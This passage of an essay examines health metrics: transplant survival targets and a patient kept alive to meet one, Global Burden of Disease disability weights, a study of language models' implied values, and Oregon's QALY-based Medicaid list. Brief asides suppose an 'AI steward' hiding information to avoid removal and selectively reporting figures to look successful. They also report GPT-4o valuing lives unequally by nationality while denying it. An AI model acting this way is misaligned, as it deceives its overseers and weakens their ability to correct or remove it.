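Hospitals can also improve their survival rates by refusing risky patients, because the rates don't count people who die waiting for a transplant. Risk adjustment should remove this incentive, but only if doctors trust it. Suppose the registry's model estimates that a very sick patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying within a year of surgery, while the surgeon thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The surgeon would then expect accepting the patient to add 0.3 to the hospital's deaths above the registry's prediction, even if the patient would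 almost certainly die without the transplant.

ProPublica reports that some centres turned away patients they considered too sick, or rejected imperfect organs. CMS later said that its requirements had led to programmes "potentially avoiding" certain patients and to many organs going unused, according to Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens*. There was a precedent in New York, where publishing individual heart surgeons' death rates led to refusals of high-risk patients, according to Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*.

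### Do deaths rise after the date?

If hospitals often prolonged life to reach a target date, deaths should be unusually rare just before it and unusually common just after. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) found something like this in 595,089 American admissions for major heart surgery. The risk of dying in hospital rose abruptly around day 30, the cut-off for a common measure of surgical quality, for no clear medical reason that they could see. They suggested that doctors' behaviour might explain the rise but did not claim to have shown this. They placed the rise between day 20 and day 35, so it may have begun before the cut-off.

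Qiu and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths after day 30 in any of 158 hospitals, but their test appears to have been unable to detect one. For each hospital, they seem to have compared five daily death rates before the cut-off with five after it. Even if every later rate were higher than every earlier one, chance would produce that ordering once in 252 tries, or 0.4 per cent of the time, and they required a result below 0.03 per cent. Their survival curve for all 1.7 million admissions is better evidence, and it has no visible drop at day 30. They also cite a study of bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York that found no rise.

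*Mortality around the One-Year Survival Metric after Liver Transplantation* (Blebea, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) followed 67,245 liver recipients. Deaths did not fall in the five days before the one-year anniversary. They rose somewhat in the two weeks after it, but not over the following month, and the rise could be chance. Programmes close to a bad rating also showed no clear change, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change. Lung recipients may be an exception, with a 33 per cent higher risk of death in the 30 days after day 365.

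Doctors therefore don't seem to delay deaths routinely, at least after liver transplants. But these studies all measure deaths soon after a cut-off. They would have missed Young's case, the best-documented example of the practice, because he lived for almost three years after his cut-off.

### The rules since 2019

On 30 September 2019, nine days after Young's anniversary, CMS published its decision to drop the survival requirement for programmes seeking re-approval. New programmes must still meet it. Some commenters on the proposal feared that CMS would no longer notice failing programmes. CMS (2019) replied that the registry would continue to publish outcomes every six months, and that inspectors would investigate complaints and still check how hospitals dealt with mistakes.

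A second overseer kept using one-year survival. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system under a federal contract, relied on it alone to identify weak programmes until its board approved four measures in December 2021. UNOS's *Two new transplant performance metrics now in effect* and The Alliance describe them and their planned starting dates:

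- how many transplanted organs fail within 90 days, compared with the expected number (July 2022)
- how many of the organs still working at 90 days fail by the end of the year (July 2022)
- how often the programme accepts organs offered to it (July 2023)
- how many of its patients die before receiving a transplant (July 2024 at the earliest)

The first two measures keep the old incentive and add another date. They count a patient's death as an organ failure, so a man who will never wake still counts as a success on day 90 and day 365 if his transplanted heart is beating. The last two discourage programmes from refusing organs or leaving sick patients waiting, though a programme might still decline to put such patients on its list.

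OPTN has since relaxed its survival tests for adults. It now flags a programme when there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its organs fail at over 2.25 times the expected rate, rather than the previous 1.75 times. OPTN proposed the change to remove barriers to more transplants, with a goal of 60,000 from deceased donors in 2026. In the simplified Newark example, seven deaths are 2.17 times the expected number, so Young's death might not have triggered an inquiry under the new threshold. However, OPTN tests the two periods separately, and a cluster of deaths in one of them could still trigger an inquiry.

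There is little evidence on how these changes have affected patients. *Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation* gives one-year survival of 90.9 per cent for hearts transplanted between October 2018 and June 2021, compared with 91.5 per cent in an earlier group. Chance could explain the difference, and the later period includes the pandemic and a new system for allocating hearts. Survival clearly did not fall sharply when CMS relaxed its rule, but these figures can't show whether more patients who would once have been refused got a transplant. ProPublica reports that one-year survival at Newark for transplants between January 2021 and June 2023 was still below the national average.

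### A success that nobody had agreed to

Newark did not require patients to state before surgery what care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, and Young had not done so. Even if the doctors had told his sister everything, she might have kept him alive. She told ProPublica that she wasn't ready to remove his ventilator, though she was considering an order not to resuscitate him. The programme's survival rate would have been the same if she had made that choice fully informed. The rate measured only whether Young was alive on 21 September 2019, regardless of whether he would have wanted to be or whether his sister, whom he had chosen to decide for him, knew enough to judge.

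Zucker's defence was that keeping Young alive served "the global good of the future transplant recipients". This is a serious argument, because programmes did close, and patients could then lose their nearest chance of a heart. But it does not explain why the family could not be told. Andrea Young could have weighed the programme's future against her brother's interests, and the doctors withheld the choice because she might have decided against them. An AI steward that expected to save millions of lives by staying in charge could use the same reasoning to justify hiding almost anything that might lead people to remove it.

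The deception became public because employees gave recordings to a reporter. The hospital had a compliance hotline and an ethics consultation team, but neither had received a complaint about the transplant patients. Federal inspectors confirmed much of the story but also found that staff had violated patients' rights by sharing their information with a journalist.

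## The Global Burden of Disease: who decides how bad a disability is

Unlike a one-year survival rate, DALYs would have distinguished Darryl Young from a heart patient who went home and back to work. For its 2013 round, the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) gave the severe long-term effects of a traumatic brain injury a disability weight of 0.637, so a year lived with them counts as nearly two-thirds of a year lost. This describes Young's last years better than "alive" does, but it depends on a weight that somebody had to choose.

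The GBD began in 1991 and published its first estimates, for 106 conditions, in 1993 (Bhutta, 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). The latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories. Chen et al. (2015) warn in *The evolution of the DALY* that estimates for the same population can differ vastly depending on the assumptions used. The disability weights are among the most important of those assumptions, and researchers have changed them several times.

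### The first weights

*Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) sets out the choices behind the original DALY. The DALY divided all disability into six classes, and a panel of public health experts gave each class a weight. The heaviest weight, 0.92, went to people who needed help with eating, washing or using the toilet, so a year of such a person's life counted as about one month of health.

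The formula also valued years differently according to age, on the ground that children and old people depend on adults. The value of a year at age *x* was proportional to:

*x* × e^(−*x*/25)

The weight given to a year of life started at zero at birth, peaked at 25 and then declined. A year at the age of 5 counted for about 45 per cent as much as a year at 25, and a year at 70 for about 46 per cent. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective donations, asks in *What values do we need keep in mind about DALY part I* whether the death of an infant is really less bad than the death of a 25-year-old.

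Murray then discounted future years by 3 per cent annually. At that rate, a healthy year gained ten years from now is worth 26 per cent less than one gained today, according to *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*. Leaving age weights aside, a newborn who could have lived 80 years loses about 30 discounted years, and a sixty-year-old with 20 years left loses about 15. The newborn's death therefore counts as twice as great a loss as the sixty-year-old's, instead of four times as great without discounting. Discounting also limits the loss from any death to about 33 years, however long the person could have lived.

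Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain one reason economists discount health in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. Suppose a vaccination programme costs $100 whenever it runs and always saves the same number of healthy years. If analysts discount the money but not the health, running it next year costs $97 in today's terms for the same benefit. Waiting another year looks better still, so on paper the best plan is never to vaccinate anybody. Some economists reply that this paradox has little practical importance, since health ministries can't postpone everything.

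Anand and Hanson (1997), in their critical review *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both age weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also accused the measure's proponents of confusing measuring the burden of disease with deciding how to spend money on it, which requires different information. For example, a ministry might be able to prevent either 100 DALYs among people who are otherwise healthy and comfortable or 95 among people who are poor and already ill. Somebody estimating the burden of disease can reasonably just report both numbers. But a minister who simply minimises total DALYs has to choose the healthier group, because the total doesn't account for who was worse off to begin with. Anand and Hanson concluded that allocating resources this way is inequitable.

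### A thousand healthy people or 2,500 blind ones

For its 1996 revision, the GBD replaced the six classes with weights for 483 conditions. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts set the weights at a meeting in Geneva. They agreed on 22 indicator conditions and placed the rest by comparison with those. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) adds that most of the experts came from rich countries, although many of the conditions mainly affect people in poor ones.

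The panel used the *person trade-off*, a method in which respondents judge how many people would have to receive one benefit for it to be as good as giving another benefit to a fixed number of people. The method had two versions, one about extending lives and the other about curing people.

In the life-extension question, a panel member chose between keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for another year and keeping a larger number of people with a condition such as blindness alive for the same year. If the two options seemed equal at 2,500 blind people, a year with blindness was worth 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 0.4 of a healthy year, and the disability weight of blindness was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the cure question, the panel member chose between keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for a year and giving some number of blind people a year of full health. At a weight of 0.6, each cure was worth 0.6 of a healthy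 year, so the options should have seemed equal at 1,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,667 cures.

The World Health Organization was still using a weight of 0.6 for blindness in its 2004 estimates. That weight implied, roughly, that extending the lives of 1,000 sighted people was as good as extending the lives of 2,500 blind people.

Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected most strongly to a rule that each person's answers to the two questions had to agree. Someone who believes that a blind person's life is as worth saving as anyone else's would answer 1,000 to the life-extension question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. The same person may well think that curing 5,000 blind people would do as much good as extending 1,000 lives, which gives a weight of 0.2. The rule treats these answers as contradictory, so to keep the 0.2, the respondent must agree that 1,000 sighted people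 are worth as much as 1,250 blind people.

Those answers are consistent. Someone can want to cure blindness without thinking that blind people have less claim to stay alive, just as someone can want to end poverty without rationing ambulances by income. Arnesen and Nord argued that the rule in effect forced people to violate their own ethical beliefs, and that the resulting weights were largely artefacts of the procedure.

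In May 1998 a European research project taught the method to visiting teams at a workshop in Rotterdam. Arnesen and Nord afterwards surveyed the 11 other visiting participants as part of their evidence. The organisers complained that they had also been present but were not surveyed. Arnesen and Nord replied that people running a training session could hardly judge how it felt to be trained. The sample is small, but the logical objection doesn't depend on it.

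The weights were at least repeatable. *Disability Weights*, an essay on how the GBD derived them, notes that nine other groups of experts attempted the same exercise, and that their average results agreed fairly well with the Geneva panel's. This makes it unlikely that the panel's ten members skewed the results. It doesn't answer Arnesen and Nord's objection, because different groups can agree on the answer to a flawed question.

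### Which of these two people is healthier?

The GBD started again for its 2010 round. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes surveys of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and of another 16,328 on the web. The question put to these members of the general public was much simpler than before. Interviewers described two imaginary people with different conditions in plain language and asked which of them was healthier.

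Respondents chose the healthier of two people and didn't have to put a number on either condition. Each person in the household surveys compared 15 pairs, which a computer drew at random from 108 conditions, and the web survey extended the list to 220. The researchers turned 379,492 such answers into weights based on how much people disagreed. If respondents split evenly over two conditions, the conditions are presumably about equally bad, while near-unanimous answers mean they are far apart. A statistical model called a probit regression puts two conditions at the same point on a line when opinion divides 50–50, one unit apart when 84 per cent agree, and two units apart when 98 per cent do.

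This produces a ranking with distances, like a map without a scale. It can show that moderate dementia is much worse than mild dementia, but not whether either is close to death. For that, some web respondents compared two health programmes, one that saved lives and one that prevented a lasting illness, for 30 of the conditions. Somebody who thought that preventing 5,000 cases of an illness did as much for the population's health as preventing 1,000 deaths was in effect giving that illness a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. The researchers fitted a line between these answers and the positions of the same 30 conditions on the map, then used it to convert all 220. (They did this on a transformed scale that kept every result between 0 and 1.)

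The question about programmes resembles the old cure question, but it no longer forces anyone to say whose life is more worth extending, which was the worst feature of the Geneva method. The answers still determine how illness compares with death, and they came only from web respondents. Of those who took the web survey, 93 per cent had higher education, compared with 4 per cent in Bangladesh and 1 per cent in Tanzania. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions.

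On the simpler question of who is healthier, people largely agreed. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This was evidence against a common criticism of universal weights, that judgments about disability vary too much between cultures. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a short description leaves out most of what makes a disability easier or harder to live with in a particular place. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) derived weights from the answers of residents of a poor part of Cape Town, and these differed significantly from the universal ones. The Netherlands has since derived its own national weights, in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*.

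The GBD dropped age weighting and discounting in the same round, and the World Health Organization followed. A healthy year now counts the same in these totals at any age or date. Many studies of whether a treatment is worth its cost still use discounting, commonly at 3 per cent. WHO guidance from 2021 recommends reporting such results both with health discounted at 3 per cent and with health undiscounted, which at least lets readers see how much the choice matters.

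### What the descriptions left out

The new method made the weights depend heavily on wording. Descriptions in the household surveys had at most 35 words, and each word had to do a good deal of work. In the 2010 results, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033, slightly less than a tension headache at 0.040. (The headache counts only while it lasts, but that still makes a year of total deafness better than a year of headache.)

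Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, tested some of the descriptions again with 30,660 new respondents in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The new description of severe deafness mentioned difficulty communicating with and relating to other people. Deaf people had been just as isolated in 2010, but the description used then did not mention it. The weight for complete hearing loss rose to 0.215, more than six times its earlier value. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck also rose about sixfold, from 0.047 to 0.296, after the researchers added incontinence to its description.

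The table shows how four weights changed. The first column gives the weights used in the World Health Organization's 2004 estimates, most of which came from the Geneva panel.

| Condition | 2004 | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Profound hearing loss | up to 0.33 | 0.031 | 0.204 |
| Infertility (never had a child) | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Loss of fingers, not the thumb | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

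Other weights rose in 2010. The weight for acute low back pain went from 0.06 to 0.27, and dependence on heroin and similar drugs was given 0.64, up from a single weight of 0.25 for all illicit drugs. Salomon and colleagues suspect that part of the increase for drug dependence came from naming the drugs, because most descriptions left out the cause of a condition. Respondents who disapproved of drug use may have rated people dependent on drugs as less healthy.

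Individuals were also fairly inconsistent. When 7,810 people saw the same pair twice, as the first and fifteenth question, only 71 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. Much of this noise averages out across thousands of respondents, so the totals are more consistent than individual answers. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by not having heard that deafness is lonely.

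When the researchers repeated the questions about life-saving programmes in Europe, the answers did not seem valid, so they reused the 2010 answers to place death on the scale. *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, the 2021 round of the GBD, still took its weights from these surveys in nine countries and on the web. The weight of illness relative to death in global health statistics therefore depended on the judgment of educated volunteers who filled in an online form in 2010 and 2011.

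### A loss of health or the worth of a life

Defenders of disability weights say that a weight of 0.2 describes lost health, and that critics are wrong to read it as meaning the person matters a fifth less. In a letter responding to *The value of DALY life*, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who had run the Rotterdam workshop, also argued that if disability had a weight of zero, preventing or curing it would count as no benefit, and a health service that used the weights to set its budget would spend nothing on it. They wrote that this would really discriminate against disabled people.

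Arnesen and Nord replied that they had criticised a particular question, not the intentions of the people who asked it. They preferred to believe that the DALY's creators valued blind and sighted lives equally. But they quoted an awkward 1997 passage in which Murray and a co-author defended the method by reporting that people, after deliberation, consistently prefer "to extend the life of healthy individuals" over the lives of those in worse health. Murray seems to have moved away from the method soon afterwards, and by May 1999 he and two colleagues had proposed a different approach.

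The 2010 reform adopted the defenders' position by having the survey ask who is healthier, not whose life is better or more worth saving. But "healthier" fits some disabilities badly. A blind woman who swims every morning and is never ill is healthy in the ordinary sense of the word, and respondents may have answered with that sense in mind. Turner and colleagues report the criticism that measuring lost health undervalues permanent disabilities like blindness, which can affect somebody's whole life without making them unwell. Salomon and colleagues themselves suggest that this may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell so far.

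The defence also holds only while the number is used to describe the burden of disease. Once somebody uses DALYs to decide whom to treat, extending a disabled person's life counts for less, as it does with QALYs, even if nobody intends it. Ten more years of life prevent 10 DALYs for a sighted person, but for a blind person only 4 at the old weight and about 8 at the new one. The lower weight makes the gap smaller, but it also makes curing blindness look less worthwhile. If a programme can prevent a year of blindness for $100, each DALY costs $167 at a weight of 0.60 and $513 at 0.195. The programme would have to compete for money with others whose cost per DALY had not tripled.

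No weight avoids both problems, because the same number has to represent both how bad it is to be blind and how much is lost when a blind person dies. Arnesen and Nord's respondent gave 0.2 to one question and 0 to the other, and a single weight can't match both answers.

### Better figures without better health

When the disability weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195, the calculated loss per million blind people fell from 600,000 healthy years annually to 195,000, although no one's sight had improved. The difference is 405,000 DALYs a year. A government would have to prevent 13,500 deaths, each taking 30 years of life, to reduce its total by as much.

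The GBD's researchers had no reason to flatter anybody. Each round recalculates earlier years, back to 1990, so that a trend within one round uses the same weights throughout. Only someone who compared a new total with one from an older publication would make the crudest error, which is to mistake revised weights for progress. An AI steward that wanted to look successful could encourage that mistake, but a competent critic would catch it quickly.

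Applying the same weights to every year still leaves a problem, because the choice of weights affects which changes count as improvements. Suppose that during a steward's first ten years, the number of totally deaf people in a country falls by a million and the number of blind people rises by a million. With the 2010 weights, the country loses an extra 195,000 healthy years annually to blindness and regains 33,000 from deafness, so it is worse off by 162,000 DALYs. With the 2013 weights, it loses 187,000 and regains 215,000, so it is better off by 28,000. Both calculations apply the same weights throughout and take them from large, honest surveys, but a few words about loneliness in the description of deafness are enough to reverse the result.

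The 2013 weights are uncertain enough that the small success might not be real. The ranges are 0.124 to 0.260 for blindness and 0.144 to 0.307 for complete hearing loss. A steward looking for good news could publish only the central estimate and leave out the uncertainty, even though the country's health had not clearly changed.

So whoever controls the disability weights can influence the verdict without falsifying any medical records. The Soviet statisticians added a few weeks to reported life expectancy by picking the life table that rounded up to 70. Rewriting the description of a disability can change the result far more, and it is harder to call dishonest because every description leaves something out.

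### If an AI supplied the weights

An AI steward might replace surveys with language models, which can answer millions of paired comparisons at little cost and without tiring. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Utility Engineering*, but to find out what the models valued rather than to use their answers.

They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world each model preferred. The model had to reply with a single letter, A or B. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, in case a model simply favoured whatever came first. They then fitted a statistical model much like the one behind the 2010 disability weights. It assigns each outcome an average value μ and a variability σ, and predicts how often the language model will choose outcome *x* over outcome *y*:

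P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50 per cent and larger differences into probabilities closer to 100 per cent. The larger language models had fairly orderly preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

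To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

value of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They could use two such curves to work out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. In a separate comparison that measured wellbeing in QALYs, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

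These results are alarming, but the ratio of ten is weaker evidence of a strong national preference than it sounds. In the formula, *a* measures how much the language model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If the difference in *b* is 0.46, one life in the favoured country equals 1.6 in the other when *a* is 1, and 10 when *a* is 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nations or from a weak one in a model that responds little to the number of lives. In the example where *a* is 0.2, with σ at 1 for both outcomes, the model would choose one favoured life over five others only about 54 per cent of the time. That is still a bad way to value lives, but a choice so close to chance reflects confusion more than a firm preference.

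The forced choice is also a problem because it gives a model no way to treat lives as equal when the numbers are the same, and no room to reason. The model's answers may reflect associations between words more than any value it would act on. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and checking whether the model named the option their method had valued most highly. The largest models did so just over 60 per cent of the time, which is much better than chance and hard to explain if the values were meaningless, but the values still failed to predict many choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) instead looks for models' values in clinical decisions, which are closer to the choices a health service makes.

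GPT-4o is an old model, and its exchange rates are weak evidence of what a later model's would be. The more lasting problem is how to tell whether an AI's weights are wrong. A second AI could check them, but two sets of weights, like two lists of deaths, are a good check on each other only if they are independent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the values of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, probably because they learn from much the same text.

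Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models to share the values of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. But they simulated the assembly in their experiment, using profiles based on American census data. A steward that asked simulated citizens how bad blindness is would be relying on its own idea of what blind and sighted people think.

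The GBD corrected its weight for deafness because it had published the descriptions, and outside commentators could see what was missing from them. No one had written down GPT-4o's exchange rates, so researchers had to infer them from a large number of forced choices, and the model's own account of its values would have misled them. To check the weights an AI steward uses, people would need to be able to question it in the same way and ask each other the same questions.

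## Oregon's treatment list and the dispute over QALYs in American law

Researchers use the disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease study mainly to describe how much health people lose. Oregon used similar numbers to help decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the insurance programme for poor Americans that the states run with federal money. In 1990 a state commission ranked treatments partly by how much they improved quality of life, and the state planned to stop paying for those at the bottom.

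Oregon wanted to insure many more of the working poor and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. Jean Thorne, the state's Medicaid director, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that officials wanted to establish that "everyone in Oregon has a right to health care".

### Tooth caps ahead of appendicitis

Five doctors, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker drew up the list. Their first version used a cost-benefit formula that included an early form of the QALY, and it produced some odd results. Oregon might have paid for capping teeth but not for emergency surgery for appendicitis, which can kill within days.

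Some invented prices show how a reasonable-looking formula can do this. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and raises the patient's quality weight by 0.1 for four years. That is 0.4 QALYs, at $100 per QALY. An appendix operation costs $6,000 and gives a young patient 48 more years in full health, which is 48 QALYs at $125 each. The tooth cap costs less per QALY, so it ranks higher. The arithmetic is correct, since $6,000 would pay for 150 caps and gain 60 QALYs. But the formula doesn't include the conviction, which nearly everyone holds, that it would be wrong to let a patient die to treat 150 sore teeth.

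The commissioners changed the method and moved some treatments by hand to fit what they took to be the community's values. By the summer of 1991 they had ranked 709 treatments, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top and the care of babies born without brains at the bottom.

### The rejection of 1992

Oregon needed federal permission to depart from Medicaid's usual rules. On 3 August 1992, Louis Sullivan, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), refused it. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) had come into force the month before, and HHS (1992) concluded that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

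The main evidence was a telephone survey of Oregon residents about quality of life. HHS argued that the survey turned stereotypes into numbers, because people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of people who have it. Oregon's own commission had also acknowledged in its report that people who had lived with a health problem thought it less severe than people who had not did.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. HHS pointed to the state's own statistical analysis, which replaced every survey value with 0.5. More than 120 treatments then moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161, so the survey clearly mattered. But the analysis doesn't show that the survey hurt disabled people, because setting every value to 0.5 also erases real differences between mild and terrible conditions. HHS reported how far treatments moved, but not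 whether the ones disabled people needed had moved up or down.

Some individual entries also troubled HHS. Oregon would have covered liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for those with alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690). HHS saw no medical reason for the difference. It suggested that Oregon instead require, as Medicare did, evidence that an alcoholic patient had enough support to stay in rehabilitation.

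The most far-reaching objection was to the commissioners' manual adjustments. The commissioners had favoured treatments that restored people's health and "ability to function", so a treatment that saved someone's life but left them disabled tended to rank lower. HHS told Oregon to redo the list without considering quality of life or the ability to function, though the state could still consider cost and other factors unrelated to disability. But restoring the ability to function is also the main reason to replace a worn-out hip, and HHS left Oregon to work out how to value the operation without considering that benefit.

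The Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993 but, according to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, still had concerns about the ADA and asked for more changes. Oregon began using the list in 1994. In a later version of the method, state officials sorted treatments into weighted categories, such as 75 for managing chronic disease, 65 for comforting the dying and 40 for treating fatal conditions like appendicitis. A treatment's place on the list depended on factors including its category and "healthy life years", a measure related to the QALY.

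### What federal law forbids

Congress restricted the use of QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health reform. The provision, quoted by AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, bars a federally backed research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care. It also bars the government from using such a threshold to decide coverage or payment under Medicare, which insures older people and some disabled people. Both bans extend to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability".

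The law bars Medicare from refusing to pay for a drug because each QALY it gains costs more than a set threshold, say $100,000, but researchers may still publish how many QALYs the drug gains. The Inflation Reduction Act, which let Medicare negotiate drug prices, contains a further safeguard against misuse of QALYs, according to *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), an overview by the advocacy group PIPC. Kansteiner (2026) reports in *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* that the government codified the negotiation framework in Medicare's rules in November 2026.

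Neither limit applies to Medicaid, the programme that Oregon's list was for. The National Council on Disability, which advises the federal government, has called for a ban on QALYs in all federal programmes, and PIPC supports a bill to that effect. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reports that Republicans passed an earlier version in the House along party lines in February 2024, and that a leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine President Biden's drug price policies. That version never became law. Its successor, the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), was still in committee a year after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025).

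The Democrats had some reason to be suspicious, though the objection to QALYs isn't wrong just because it suits drug companies. A limit on the cost of a QALY also limits what a drug company can charge, and The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory* notes that the drugmakers' trade group pressed Oregon's drug affordability board not to use the measure.

The broadest restriction came from HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), in force since July 2024, which rewrote the rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a 1973 law that applies to all recipients of federal money, including state Medicaid programmes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars these recipients from denying or limiting treatment using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the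 basis of disability".

Groom Law Group's *HHS updates regulations implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that non-discriminatory value assessments remain legal. A state could presumably still use QALYs to compare two migraine drugs, since neither extends life. AAFA supported the rule but pointed out that the 2010 law was not limited to life extension, and that other ways of measuring value can also discount disabled people's lives.

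### The end of Oregon's list

Oregon's legislature considered its own ban in 2023. The Oregon Health Authority warned that the bill covered all quality-of-life measures and would deprive officials of evidence, especially about services important to disabled people. The bill failed, and a narrower one passed the next year.

*Changes to HERC statute* (Gingerich, 2024), a presentation by the director of the commission that keeps the list, explains that the new law bars the commission from using QALYs and similar measures from January 2025. The commission may still consider patients' own reports of pain or of how well they function. Staff planned to black out the QALYs in research papers before commissioners read them. Gingerich says that recent uses of QALYs had in most cases supported covering more treatment. If so, the law removed evidence that had often helped patients, possibly including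 disabled ones.

On 1 January 2027 the list will stop determining what Oregon covers. The list now has 641 lines, and the state funds 470 of them, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026). Federal officials confirmed in January 2026 that Oregon may no longer refuse a treatment because of its rank on the list, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators. The state will have to cover whatever is medically necessary within broad categories of care, as other states do, and will keep the list only as guidance on what counts as necessary.

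Disability Rights Oregon (2025) attributes this to the commission's continued use of QALYs. The reason given in the official documents is that Oregon must follow Medicaid's ordinary rules on the amount, duration and scope of care. The dispute over QALYs may have influenced federal officials, but those documents don't mention it.

The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says that nobody will lose coverage and that some patients, including people with fibromyalgia and tension headaches, will gain it. The state expects the extra treatment to raise its payments to the organisations that manage care by only 0.7 per cent, so by the end Oregon was saving very little by refusing necessary treatments below the line.

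### Britain keeps the QALY

In England, the QALY is still central to decisions about new medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it gives and compares the result with a threshold. POST, the British Parliament's science office, gives the example of a woman who would live for three years without a treatment and five with it. With the treatment, her quality weight is 0.97, so she has 5 × 0.97 = 4.85 QALYs, 3.02 more than without it. The treatment is therefore worth up to £90,600 at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, or up to £105,700 at £35,000.

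In 2026 NICE raised the range it applies to medicines from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reports that this was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999. A trade deal with the United States, where Medicare is not allowed to use such a threshold, helped to bring it about. NICE explains that the change also applies to evaluations that were already under way, and it expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already evaluates about 70 a year and recommends 91 per cent of them.

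Ministers chose the new threshold, which NICE could not adopt without a direction from the health secretary. NICE argued that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. NICE does not always maximise QALYs when it thinks fairness requires otherwise. For very rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, although the same money would buy several times as many QALYs elsewhere.

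If the woman in POST's example also had an unrelated permanent disability that lowered her quality weight by 0.3, with or without the treatment, she would gain 2.42 QALYs instead of 3.02. Her gain in the first three years would be the same, so the whole difference comes from the two added years, each of which counts for 0.3 less. NICE judges medicines for groups of patients rather than individuals, but the same deduction applies to a medicine that extends the lives of people who all have a lasting disability.

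### Ten years or six

The deduction can determine who lives when two people will die without a treatment and only one can receive it. Either could live ten more years with the treatment, but one is otherwise in full health and the other has a permanent disability with a quality weight of 0.6. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 6, so an AI steward that maximised QALYs would save the first. It would make the same choice every time, even if the disabled person's weight were 0.99, because a maximiser always chooses the larger total, however small the difference.

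The British philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy". *QALYfying the value of life* (Harris, 1987) describes a woman left with a poor quality of life by some disaster. She later needs life-saving treatment but ranks too low to get it because of the first misfortune: "along come QALYs and finish her off!"

Harris accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient, who may well prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But it doesn't follow that this patient should die so that somebody else can have the healthy year. The preference is about the patient's own life, and Harris argues that advocates of QALYs wrongly apply it to a choice between two people who both want to live.

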